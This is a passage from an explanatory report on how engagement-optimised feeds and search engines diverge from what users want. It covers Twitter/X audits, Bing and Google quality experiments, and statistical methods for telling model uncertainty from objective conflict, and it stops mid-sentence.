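Users preferred the algorithm's tweets overall by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological list. Both differences are small. If people's averages followed a normal distribution, the first would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and the second would move them to about the 43rd. Surprisingly, a ranking system trained on huge amounts of user behaviour barely beat a chronological list overall.

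The algorithm did better on the measure Twitter was pursuing. Milli and colleagues cite the company's own experiments, in which people spent more time on the service with the personalized timeline. Objective conflict would produce this combination of longer use and almost no gain in stated preference. But the combination doesn't prove that conflict explains each unwanted tweet, because the survey did not test whether participants would have clicked on or replied to the political tweets they disliked. The model may have made a prediction error on some of these tweets by overestimating how likely participants were to engage with them.

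The partisanship and hostility figures also depend on how many tweets are political, because any tweet that the reader did not consider political counted as zero. Suppose two of ten chronological tweets are political and each has a partisanship of 1, giving an average of 0.2. If four of the ten personalized tweets are political and equally partisan, the average doubles to 0.4. The effect of 0.24 can therefore come from a larger number of political tweets, stronger partisanship in those tweets, or both. The 0.75 for anger avoids this problem because it compares political tweets only with other political tweets.

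The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and more of them were Democrats (56 percent compared with 43 percent). The effects on partisanship and hostility held among both left-leaning and right-leaning users. The results were broadly similar when the researchers replaced the readers' labels with labels from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. People often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so its past choices can also affect the chronological list, and the comparison may miss part of its influence.

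### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a third list. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a person rated 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, then kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's list, this one had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

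Nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by people on the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this list and Twitter's. Ranking by stated preference could make a feed more pleasant partly by making it more of an echo chamber.

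The researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, roughly half of them selected by Twitter's algorithm, so few civil tweets from the other side may have been available, even for people who might have welcomed them. Ties were also broken at random, so if someone said yes to fourteen tweets, chance decided which four to leave out. When the researchers instead broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and people saw no more of their own side than in the original lists.

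The survey also asked about tweets one at a time, so nobody gave an opinion of the whole list. A reader may say no to every tweet from the other party and still prefer a more varied feed.

### Personal values and the For You feed

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared X's feed with people's general values instead of their opinions of individual posts. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's Following and For You feeds. The Following feed supplied posts from accounts the person followed, and the For You feed showed which of those posts X's algorithm favored.

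Participants stated how much they cared about 19 basic values from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition and rule conformity. The researchers trained a language model on human judgments to label the values each post expressed. They then estimated which values were associated with a better chance of a post being promoted from the followed accounts to For You. They call this *amplification*.

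They compared people's values with the feeds using Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. An invented example with four values shows how a person can follow accounts that suit them while the algorithm favors other posts.

| Value | Person's own order | Order by frequency in followed accounts | Order by amplification |
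|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Protecting nature | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tradition | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Rule conformity | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The correlation with this person's own order is 0.8 for the followed accounts and −0.4 for amplification. In the real data, the averages were 0.30 and −0.15. People mostly followed accounts whose posts expressed their own values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts that fitted those values less well.

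X's algorithm most amplified posts expressing rule conformity, societal security and tradition. It demoted posts about caring, dependability, concern for all people and the preservation of nature. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, whose average correlation with amplification was −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. When Epstein and colleagues repeated the study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The evidence is therefore stronger for a difference between the parties than for a mismatch among all users.

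Participants sensed that the algorithm amplified values different from their own, but they underestimated the difference. The average correlation between their own values and those they believed the algorithm amplified was 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats.

A For You feed can mostly match a person's values even when the correlation for amplification is negative. Suppose someone values caring more than tradition, and the accounts they follow publish 60 posts about caring and 20 about tradition. If the algorithm promotes 20 percent of the caring posts and 30 percent of the tradition posts, For You will contain 12 posts about caring and 6 about tradition. The algorithm promotes tradition posts at a higher rate, contrary to the person's preference, but caring posts still outnumber them two to one.

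### Replies as a possible cause

If X trains its model on users' behaviour, a mismatch could begin there. Epstein and colleagues therefore looked at what participants liked, reposted and replied to in the next 24 hours. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 for the two parties. Replies did not, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans.

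People sometimes reply to a post because it annoys them, and X has given predicted replies a high weight. Epstein and colleagues, citing documentation from 2023, say that a reply counted for up to 27 times as much as a like. Another reading of that documentation, relayed by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, would put the figure at 54 times. This weighting could create a loop in which a user argues with a post, the model correctly predicts more such replies, and the feed shows the user more posts to argue with.

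The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement. If that share applies to the labeled actions, the result for replies is based on about 65 replies. The high weight on replies comes from documentation published more than a year before the researchers collected the feeds. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. One test would be to lower the weight on replies for a random group of users and measure whether their feeds then fit their values better.

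Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* overstates the data when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That may be true of some replies, but the posts participants liked and reposted mostly matched their values. The Stanford piece also describes the participants as randomly selected, while the paper describes selection by quotas.

### What comparing two feeds can show

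Comparing For You with Following holds constant the accounts a person has chosen to follow, so any difference between the two feeds comes from selection among those accounts' posts. This is an advantage over studies that only find many angry posts in a feed, because the user might have followed angry people on purpose.

The comparison can't identify which part of the ranking system caused the difference. A high weight on replies, an inaccurate prediction of likes and a preference for posts with many reposts could each favor the same posts. The Epstein study also measured amplification only among posts from followed accounts, so its main result excludes recommended posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

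The study shows that amplification conflicts with users' stated values on average, but values are a less direct measure of what users want to see than the question Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit asked about each tweet. Someone who cares deeply about kindness may open X to follow an election and be glad to see posts about law and order. Someone else may enjoy the arguments.

X's ranking has changed since both groups collected their data, so neither audit can establish how well today's For You feed fits what its users want. Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, and the documentation X released in 2026 lists fifteen. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial, AI-assisted reading of the updated code, describes mutes and blocks as negative signals and notes a penalty for repeated posts by one author.

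### The Bing bug

In search, the best evidence of conflict comes from experiments in which the operator knows that one group received worse results. Microsoft once ran such an experiment by accident, when a bug caused its search engine, Bing, to show very poor results to some users. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) reported in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent.

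Users who didn't find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked more advertisements, which were now more useful relative to the results around them. If queries rose by exactly 10 percent and revenue by exactly 30 percent, revenue per query rose by about 18 percent. Bing's executives had a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search among their main long-term goals, so the bug would have counted as a success by those measures.

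Kohavi and colleagues broke the number of queries into parts to find one that would move in the right direction:

distinct queries per month = users × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The invented figures below show how a fault can first raise the total and later lower it.

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
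|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Soon after | 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| Once users lose patience | 1,000 | 8 | 2.2 | 17,600 |

The number of users can't be used to judge an experiment, because the experimenters set the size of each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a fall can mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. Sessions per user is easier to interpret, since satisfied people tend to come back with new tasks. Bing made it a key part of the measure it used to judge experiments. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began.

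They accepted revenue as a measure but argued that a change should raise it without lowering sessions per user. The bug would fail that condition if the experiment lasted long enough for people to start leaving.

### Making search results worse on purpose

In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) deliberately gave some users of a large commercial search engine worse results. The experiment ran for 47 days in early 2011 and involved 2.2 million American users in two groups of about equal size. One group kept the normal ranker, and the other got an older one with a simpler model. The two rankers' top ten results differed somewhat for almost every query, but the first few results were the same for many popular queries.

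The group with worse results started more sessions for the first three days. The number then fell, but the accumulated difference took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. A team that stopped the experiment after three days and looked only at sessions per user would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even though Bing had adopted that measure to avoid such mistakes.

Other signals changed immediately. Queries per session rose by more than 2 percent on the first day, and the share of successful queries, defined as those with a click followed by a stay of at least 30 seconds, fell. The 30-second rule is a crude test of a single page, but in this comparison of two large random groups, the share based on it moved in the right direction.

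Across everyone in the experiment, the lasting effect was small. People with the worse ranker were active on 0.3 percent fewer days, partly because many of them never saw a badly damaged page. Song and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who entered one of about 450 queries whose top three results had become much worse. They chose people who first entered such a query after the third week, to compare their behaviour before and after, and selected a control group in the same way.

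Soon after seeing a bad page, these users started about 5 percent fewer sessions than the control group, and the gap was about 20 percent at its largest. Their queries grew longer at first, as they tried to explain what they wanted, and later grew shorter. They also began using the engine for easier tasks. On some days, the share of queries meant only to reach a known site was up to 40 percent higher than in the control group.

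This adaptation can hide a fault. The share of queries with a click fell after people saw the bad results, then rose to about the control group's level as they searched more for sites such as Facebook and Amazon. An engineer who looked at clicks on day 40 might conclude that the ranker had recovered, when people had stopped using it for harder queries. Comparing the same kinds of query over time would reveal the change.

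Song and colleagues also tried to predict whether a frequent user would start more or fewer sessions the following week. Predictions based only on past session counts were about as accurate as guessing. A model that used clicks, query length and other signals was right about 72 percent of the time. An operator can therefore use early signs of failed searches as a warning, but still needs a long experiment to learn how many people leave.

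Sessions per user is still only a proxy for utility. People may keep using a poor search engine because it is the default on their phone, and notifications can bring them back to a feed they would rather avoid. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to start a visit, so return visits are better evidence of utility than long ones, although habit weakens that evidence in practice.

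### Google's quality study in court

In August 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Based on a study of search quality that Google conducted in 2020, the court concluded that the company would not lose search revenue if it significantly reduced the quality of its search product. The court treated this as evidence of monopoly power, because a company with strong competitors would expect to lose customers if its product got worse.

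Ryan Moulton, a Google engineer who had worked on ranking for more than 18 years, objected in a series of posts that Search Engine Roundtable collected in May 2025. He said he had set up the experiments, and wrote that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse and more when they are better. In his view, the judge had mistaken large effects for small ones, apparently treating a 1 percent change as close to zero, even though 1 percent is a lot of searches for a service that handles billions.

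Moulton also objected to comparing changes in rated quality with changes in use, because both are very noisy. He has a sound statistical point. If an analyst fits a line that predicts use from a noisy measure of quality, the noise makes the line too flat:

estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + N)

Here *V* is the variance of true quality and *N* is the variance of the random error in measuring it. If use rises by 2 percent for each point of true quality, and half the variance in measured quality is error, the estimate will be only 1 percent per point. A weak relationship can therefore mean that quality matters little or that the company measures it badly.

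His objection doesn't fully answer the court. The court's conclusion was about revenue, and Moulton said that a strict separation between search and advertising had kept him from learning how the experiments affected ad revenue. If people click more ads on worse pages, as they did at Bing, revenue can hold steady while use falls, at least for a time. Moulton also works for the company whose conduct was at issue, although he knows the experiments far better than most critics.

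Neither side's reading measures how much users lost. Users with no better alternative may search only slightly less even if the results become much less useful to them. The court's finding concerned what Google could do without losing revenue, so it is not evidence that Google lowered the quality of its ranking to earn more. Moulton said that Google runs such experiments to improve search, and that it tries to count extra searches for the same task as a drawback.

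Google sometimes expresses changes in rated quality as multiples of the effect of removing Wikipedia from its index. Moulton clarified that the comparison is meant to convey scale and that, as far as he knows, nobody ever ran an experiment that removed Wikipedia. A statement that users barely react to the loss of "a Wikipedia" of quality therefore refers to a change in raters' scores, not to users failing to find encyclopedia articles.

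### Mistaken proxies and knowing trade-offs

A bad proxy and a deliberate sacrifice of users' interests can produce the same list of results. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out what the operator knew when it chose the objective. Experiment reports can show whether anyone measured the harm, and launch decisions can show what the operator did about it. The order of events matters because a proxy chosen by mistake becomes a deliberate sacrifice if the operator learns of the harm and keeps the proxy for the money.

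Bing's bug is a clear case of a mistaken proxy. The engineers recognized that the rising numbers came from worse results and changed how they judged experiments. The audits of Twitter and X offer no comparable evidence, because feeds and surveys don't show what the company's managers knew. Those managers had an incentive to favor time on the service, which brings in advertising revenue. But Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make people more likely to keep using a service. Where that is true, an operator that ignores survey answers may be losing money as well as serving its users badly. It may ignore them simply because it has too few to train on.

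In an antitrust complaint filed in September 2023, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states allege that Amazon filled its search results with irrelevant advertisements although it knew that they made shopping worse. According to the complaint, the company called such advertisements "defects", and its founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more of them because the advertising revenue outweighed the lost sales. Amazon denies breaking the law, and its general counsel called the suit wrong on the facts and the law. In 2024, the judge let the FTC's main claims proceed. That ruling does not confirm the alleged facts, because a judge assumes they are true at that stage. The court later moved the trial from October 2026 to February 2027.

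Suppose an irrelevant advertisement earns a shop 3 cents per search and costs it 1 cent in lost profit on sales. By the alleged reasoning, the advertisement is worth showing because the shop gains 2 cents. The time shoppers spend scrolling past it isn't counted, even if a model predicts both amounts perfectly. To test the allegation, an investigator would need the results of the company's experiments on the number of advertisements, including the effects on purchases and return visits, and records of who saw those results before the company decided.

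Advertising now raises the same question for generated answers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test labeled advertisements below answers in ChatGPT and said that they would not influence the answers. Separating advertisements from answers on the screen makes them easier to recognize, but it can't establish that the answers stay the same. The Bing bug suggests a less obvious risk, which could arise even if advertisers had no influence on the text. If an operator tuned its answers to raise revenue per conversation, the tuning might favor slightly less complete answers because they leave people with more reason to click.

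An auditor could test whether advertisements directly influence answers by asking the same questions with advertisements on and off, then having people compare the answers without knowing which is which. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a few examples would prove little. If a brand appears in 20 percent of answers without advertisements and 25 percent with them, the auditor needs about 1,100 answers in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Testing whether advertisements make answers less complete would take a longer experiment that also records whether people had to ask again and whether they came back with new questions.

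## Separating uncertainty from conflict in a particular case

An audit or experiment can show that a ranking system serves its users badly on average, but an operator who receives complaints about particular results still has to find out what caused them. No single measurement is enough for this. For instance, a low confidence score reveals little about what information was missing. The procedure described here combines tests from separate lines of research.

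An investigator can rarely learn much from one result. If a model gave an item a 30 percent chance of a click and the user didn't click, the prediction may still have been right. It is better to collect several hundred similar cases, such as recommendations of one genre to one kind of user, and to state what the engineers trained the model to predict.

### What each cause predicts

The table covers the three causes in the decomposition of the gap between utility and score, as well as ambiguous requests.

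| Test | Too little data (variance) | Systematic model error | Objective conflict | Ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model calibrated on its own target for these items? | Often not, because the system picks items with scores that are too high by luck | Usually not, with errors in the same direction each time | Yes | Yes |
| Do separately trained copies of the model disagree? | Yes, widely | Often not | No | No |
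| Do unwanted results fall as the same user's history grows? | Yes, if the missing data concern the user | Little change | No | Only if the history shows which meaning the user intends |
| Does ranking the same candidates by predicted preference remove them? | Little change | Only if the new model avoids the error | Yes | Little change |
| Does asking the user to clarify remove them, with the objective unchanged? | Only if the answer supplies the missing data | Little change | Little change | Yes |

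Comparing new users with established ones is a poor way to test the effect of history. Dissatisfied users leave, so those with long histories may complain less even if the system has learned nothing about them. Long histories can also be harder for a recommender to use. In *Recommender System as Slow and Fast Thinkers*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two common recommenders and found that ranking accuracy was 21 to 22 percent lower for the 14 percent of users with the longest histories. They present this as motivation for their method, not as a statistical finding, but it is a reason to vary the history for the same user. The investigator can rerun the model with one person's latest 10, 50 and 200 actions and ask that person about each list.

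When a system ranks by stated preference, a person's answers can change both its objective and the information it has about that person. To change only the objective, engineers can train a model on other people's answers, give it the same inputs as the click model, and use it to rank the same candidates. To change only the information, they can add the user's clarification to the click model's inputs. The invented figures below show the share of unwanted results in the top ten for each combination of objective and information.

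| How the system ranks | A video feed | An ambiguous query |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted clicks, existing data | 40% | 40% |
| Predicted clicks, with the user's clarification | 37% | 12% |
| Predicted preference, existing data | 15% | 38% |
| Predicted preference, with the user's clarification | 12% | 10% |

Changing the objective removes most of the feed's unwanted results, while the search engine mainly needs to know what the user meant.

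Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets using each person's own answers, which an operator wouldn't have in advance. If an investigator also uses those answers to count the unwanted items, some of the improvement is automatic, since any item marked "no" by mistake moves down the list. The investigator can avoid this by asking the same people again later and counting with their second answers.

### Two groups with the same number of good results

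In this invented example, a video service examines two groups of 1,000 recommendations each. The model predicted a click rate of 30 percent for both groups. Everyone who clicked said afterward whether they had wanted the video, and in each group 90 recommendations led to a click on a video the person wanted.

In group A, people clicked on 300 of the videos, so the observed rate was also 30 percent. Of those who clicked, 210 said they hadn't wanted the video. The engineers trained five more copies of the model on different samples of the logs, and all five predicted close to 30 percent. The model predicted clicks accurately, but most people who clicked hadn't wanted the video, so the cause is objective conflict.

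Two checks could still change this conclusion. The first is whether the predictions are calibrated for each kind of video, not only on average. The second is whether the candidates include better videos than the ones shown. If ranking by predicted preference replaces 150 of the 210 unwanted videos with ones that people want, the click objective was keeping the wanted videos out. If it replaces almost none, retrieval or the catalogue is also part of the problem, and a new objective won't help much on its own.

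In group B, people clicked on only 120 of the 1,000 recommended videos, and 30 of them said they hadn't wanted the one they clicked. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the original model's prediction of 30 percent and the observed click rate of 12 percent, because the margin of error for 1,000 recommendations is only two or three points. For a typical video, the five copies predicted 4, 7, 11, 16 and 27 percent. Their average of 13 percent is close to the observed rate, so the original model's prediction came mainly from its sample of the logs.

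Random errors make some predictions too high and others too low. Because the system showed the videos with the highest scores, it tended to pick those it had overestimated. The cause is variance, so more data about these users and videos should help.

Disagreement among the copies alone would not have justified this conclusion. If they had predicted 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, their average would still have been 30 percent, and averaging more copies would have left an error of 18 points, which would count as systematic.

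### When both causes are present

In a third invented group, the model again predicted 30 percent. People clicked on 200 of the 1,000 videos, 110 of those 200 were unwanted, and the copies' average prediction was 22 percent. To compare the groups, the investigator can assign a recommendation a utility of 1 if it leads to a click on a wanted video and 0 otherwise. This scale is crude, but it makes it possible to estimate each term of the decomposition.

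| | Group A | Group B | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's prediction, f | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Average prediction of the copies, E[f] | 30% | 13% | 22% |
| Observed click rate, m | 30% | 12% | 20% |
| Clicks on wanted videos, u | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Objective conflict, u − m | −21 points | −3 points | −11 points |
| Systematic error, m − E[f] | 0 points | −1 point | −2 points |
| Variance, E[f] − f | 0 points | −17 points | −8 points |

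The total gap is 21 points in every group. In the mixed group, conflict accounts for about half of it. If the engineers corrected only the predictions, 110 of every 200 clicks on these videos would still be unwanted.

Splitting the mixed group may show that different users have different problems. Suppose half the recommendations went to established users, who clicked on 150 of 500 videos and hadn't wanted 100 of those. The other half went to new users, who clicked on 50 of 500 and hadn't wanted 10 of those. The model predicted a click rate of 30 percent for both groups. That was accurate for established users, whose complaints come from conflict, but three times the actual rate for new users.

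Most videos probably get some clicks that people regret, so a negative value of *u* − *m* for a video doesn't prove that the system showed it in place of a better one. The investigator needs the same figures for the videos the system should have shown instead.

### Inferring utility from return visits

Surveys are expensive, so researchers have looked for evidence of utility in behaviour that operators already record. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) use the times when a person returns. They assume a session that appealed to impulse brings the person back soon or not at all, while a useful session has a longer effect.

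Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. A person's rate of visits at time *t* is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum runs over all earlier visits, at times *t*′. The base rate μ covers visits that no earlier session caused. On average, a session directly triggers α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through utility. These effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂ respectively, with β₁ larger than β₂ on the assumption that impulse fades faster.

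In the researchers' simulations, β₁ was usually 4 and β₂ was 1. If time is measured in days, two hypothetical sessions can each trigger half a visit on average but have very different effects over time.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after a tempting session (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) | Extra visits per day after a useful session (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
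| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The model connects these effects to content by giving each user one vector for impulse and another for utility. The better a session's items match a vector, the more visits the session triggers through that effect. Engineers search for the vectors and rates that make the recorded visit times most probable. They can then rank items by the utility vector and ignore the impulse vector.

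Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with enough data from this model, the method recovers both vectors. The proof depends on conditions that ordinary logs may not meet. The content of a session can't depend on when the person visited before, but many feeds update after every visit. The sessions must also vary enough to reveal every dimension of the person's tastes, and there must be some period in which the recommendations would have been the same whenever the person arrived. Randomly chosen recommendations would come closer to meeting these conditions than a normal feed.

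All the experiments used data simulated from the same model. The estimates improved with more data, but errors in the two vectors were very high when impulse and utility faded equally fast. Ranking by estimated utility reached the highest utility possible in the simulation, while ranking by a mixture of the two vectors gave roughly half as much when the vectors were slightly opposed. The experiment on decay rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions for one simulated user. A real person who visited ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions, though engineers could pool data from people with similar tastes.

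The model also leaves out long-term addiction. If someone returns for weeks out of habit, the method would count the lasting effect as utility. Fewer visits can be misleading too. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models people who visit more often when items are useful enough, but whose interest runs down with extended use. In that model, a person may come less often after good recommendations because they have had enough for now.

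### Combining ratings with choices

Anwar and colleagues infer utility from the difference between what people choose and how they rate it. In their model of enrichment and temptation, ratings give enrichment more weight than choices do. Let *e* be enrichment and τ temptation, and let *c* and *r* be the weights on enrichment in choices and ratings. The two scores are

choice score: C = c × e + (1 − c) × τ

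rating score: F = r × e + (1 − r) × τ

If both scores and both weights were known, anyone could solve for enrichment:

e = [(1 − c)F − (1 − r)C] / (r − c)

The documentary in the earlier example had a choice score of 4.4, with *c* at 0.4. If *r* is 0.75, its rating score is 6.5, and the formula recovers the enrichment of 8. The estimate is more sensitive to errors in the scores when *r* is close to *c*. An error of half a point in the rating score changes the estimate by about 0.9 points here, but by 3 points if *r* is 0.5.

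Anwar and colleagues give each user and item separate vectors for enrichment and temptation. Real logs record which option someone picked but not the choice scores, so they estimate these vectors and the weights together, adjusting them to reduce two kinds of error. The first is the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The second occurs whenever an option the user passed over has a higher predicted choice score than the one they picked.

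The user might also have picked something outside the service. The method assumes that the service can detect when this happens, but not what the user did instead. It treats the choice scores of outside options as draws from a normal distribution and relies on a short survey to measure how enriching those options are on average.

In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, recommendations based on these estimates gave users more enrichment than four simpler methods, including ranking by ratings or by clicks. A test on MovieLens data gave the same result, but the dataset doesn't record what people saw and passed over, so the researchers reconstructed choices from the times of ratings. They also assumed that temptation didn't affect ratings, then treated the resulting estimates as the truth in a further simulation. The test therefore shows that the method works if its assumptions hold, but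 it doesn't show that the method measured what real viewers valued.

High estimated temptation and low estimated enrichment would be evidence of conflict. This evidence is weakest for items the person never tried, because the person has not rated them.

### Using a small amount of other data

Kleinberg and colleagues propose an approach that needs less survey data. An operator with too few survey answers to train a ranking model may still have enough to find out whether longer sessions are good or bad for users. Their two-selves model predicts how average utility should change with session length.

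If reflective interest and impulse are equally likely to continue after each item, so that *p* = *q*, then on average a session of *t* items has (*t* + 1)/2 items that the reflective self wanted. The average utility of such a session is

v(t + 1)/2 − Wt

Each extra item adds *v*/2 − *W*, so longer sessions are better only if an item is worth more than twice the alternative use of the time. Utility eventually rises with session length if interest is more likely to continue than impulse, and eventually falls if impulse is more likely to continue. The table applies their general formula to two invented services, with *W* set to 1.

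| Items in the session | Average utility with lasting interest (v = 2, q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | Average utility with strong impulse (v = 3, q = 0.6, p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 16.7 | −8.2 |

An operator could survey a few thousand people after sessions of different lengths and plot average satisfaction against session length. A curve that rises and then falls suggests valuable content that is hard to stop watching. The comparison could still mislead if people with long sessions have more free time, because the model assumes everyone has the same alternative to watching.

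Asking people how much they meant to watch gives a more direct estimate of *p*. In the model, the average number of unwanted items is *p*/(1 − *p*), so if people meant to watch five videos and watched nine, the four extra videos imply that *p* is 0.8. Reducing the number of unwanted videos isn't a complete goal, however, because people who never open the app don't watch any.

The number of active users is also informative. Suppose 900 people a day watch six videos each, and after a change 600 people watch nine each. Total viewing is still 5,400 videos a day, but an analyst who studies only the people who came sees sessions grow by half. The loss of 300 daily visitors suggests the change made sessions longer by appealing to impulse.

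Finally, the operator can change the interface. A suggested break gives users a chance to reflect, so if many quit right after one, impulse was probably keeping them there. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that these conclusions depend on the designer's beliefs about how a break or autoplay affects people, which the data can't supply.

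### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this need for outside assumptions is general. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns wants into actions, including all their biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

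In the earlier example, someone plans to stop watching at eleven and goes on until two. They may value the videos more than sleep and act on that preference. They may want to sleep but be unable to stop. They may have no preference and act purely from habit. They may even dislike the videos and always do the opposite of what they want. With a suitable planner, each account fits the logs perfectly, and would still fit if the logs covered every situation the person could ever face.

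Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't help, because it is very simple to assume either that they are perfectly rational and want exactly what they choose, or that they are perfectly irrational and want the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account of human biases is more complicated than either. They conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and which behaviour counts as reasonable. They don't consider the problem hopeless, since people routinely make such judgements about each other and often agree.

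The methods above depend on assumptions of this kind. Agarwal and colleagues prove that visit times can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but they assume that the slow one is utility. Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings weigh enrichment more than choices do. If the reverse were true, the same data would fit equally well with the labels "enrichment" and "temptation" swapped.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrate the problem with a simulated video recommender. Each video differs from a user's preferences by a distance Δ_R and from the user's weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers, by a distance Δ_p. The chance that the user watches to the end is

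exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

The user's reward is 10 − 100Δ_R², and doing something else is worth zero. If Δ_R² is 0.05 and Δ_p² is 0.20, the chance of a full view is 78 percent and the reward is 5. Swapping the two distances leaves the chance at 78 percent but lowers the reward to −10, so no one could distinguish the two cases using only records of full views.

When a system that knew everything about the simulated users chose the videos they were most likely to finish, users finished about 77 percent of the videos, and the average reward was about −2.4. Choosing the videos that best fitted their preferences lowered the completion rate to about 46 percent but raised the average reward to about 3. Systems that started with less knowledge of the users moved toward the harmful result as they learned.

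The limit still partly applies to surveys, because answering a question is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people judge their own values. An investigator who trusts a considered answer over a late-night click makes a normative assumption, though many users would probably accept it.

### How the tests can give a false verdict

Survey non-response can make accurate, useful recommendations look like objective conflict. Suppose 300 people click on a video and only 90 of them, or 30 percent, didn't want it. If 60 percent of those 90 answer the survey but only 10 percent of the satisfied people do, the operator receives 54 complaints and 21 favorable answers. Judging from the survey alone, the operator would estimate that 72 percent of clicks were unwanted.

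Based on the answers alone, the true share of dissatisfied users could be anywhere from 18 percent, if all 225 people who didn't answer were satisfied, to 93 percent, if none were. Following up a random sample of those 225, perhaps with a small payment, would narrow the range. Non-response can also hide conflict, because people who deleted the app in frustration never see the survey.

Logs distort the tests of calibration and disagreement when they cover only the people selected to see an item. Suppose a service has 1,000 opera fans and 1,000 other users. It recommends an opera to 900 of the fans, who click 40 percent of the time, and to 100 of the others, who click 5 percent of the time. The logged click rate is 36.5 percent (365 clicks from 1,000 recommendations), but it would be 22.5 percent if the service showed the opera to everyone. If the operator recorded each person's chance of seeing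 the opera, analysts can correct the figure by dividing each group's clicks by that chance, which is 90 percent for fans and 10 percent for the others. The 360 clicks from fans become 400 and the 5 from other users become 50, which makes 450 clicks from 2,000 people, or 22.5 percent.

This correction fails if the system never shows the opera to some users. Separately trained copies may then agree about those users because they all learned from logs with the same gap. Agreement among copies is therefore poor evidence of certainty unless the operator has shown some items at random.

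Ambiguous queries can look like conflict in several tests at once. In the earlier "CCN" example, the model puts CNN first and gives it a 60 percent chance of being the right site. The model is perfectly calibrated and its copies agree, but 400 of every 1,000 searchers complain. Re-ranking by each person's stated preference satisfies all 400 because it adds information about which site each person meant, so its success doesn't prove that the objective was wrong. Ranking by the average preference of everyone who types "CCN" would still put CNN first and satisfy none of the 400. The engine could have gotten the missing information by asking a clarifying question, without any change to the objective.

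## Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

An operator that knows why users get unwanted results can choose a repair that addresses the cause. If the system lacks information, the operator can collect more or make the results depend less on a single guess. If the system maximizes the wrong thing, the operator has to change the objective or let users overrule it. Systematic model errors need more specific corrections, such as adjusting click counts for each result's position or adding queries with exclusions to the training data.

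### Asking users what they mean

In the "CCN" example, the engine could ask whether the person wants CNN or CCN. The question would help the 400 of every 1,000 searchers who would otherwise see the wrong site first, but it would delay the other 600. If answering takes 2 seconds and a wrong first result wastes 10, asking would take the 1,000 searchers 2,000 seconds, while guessing would waste 4,000. If 90 percent of them wanted CNN, guessing would waste only 1,000 seconds.

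In general, let *p* be the probability of the likeliest meaning. Asking saves time when

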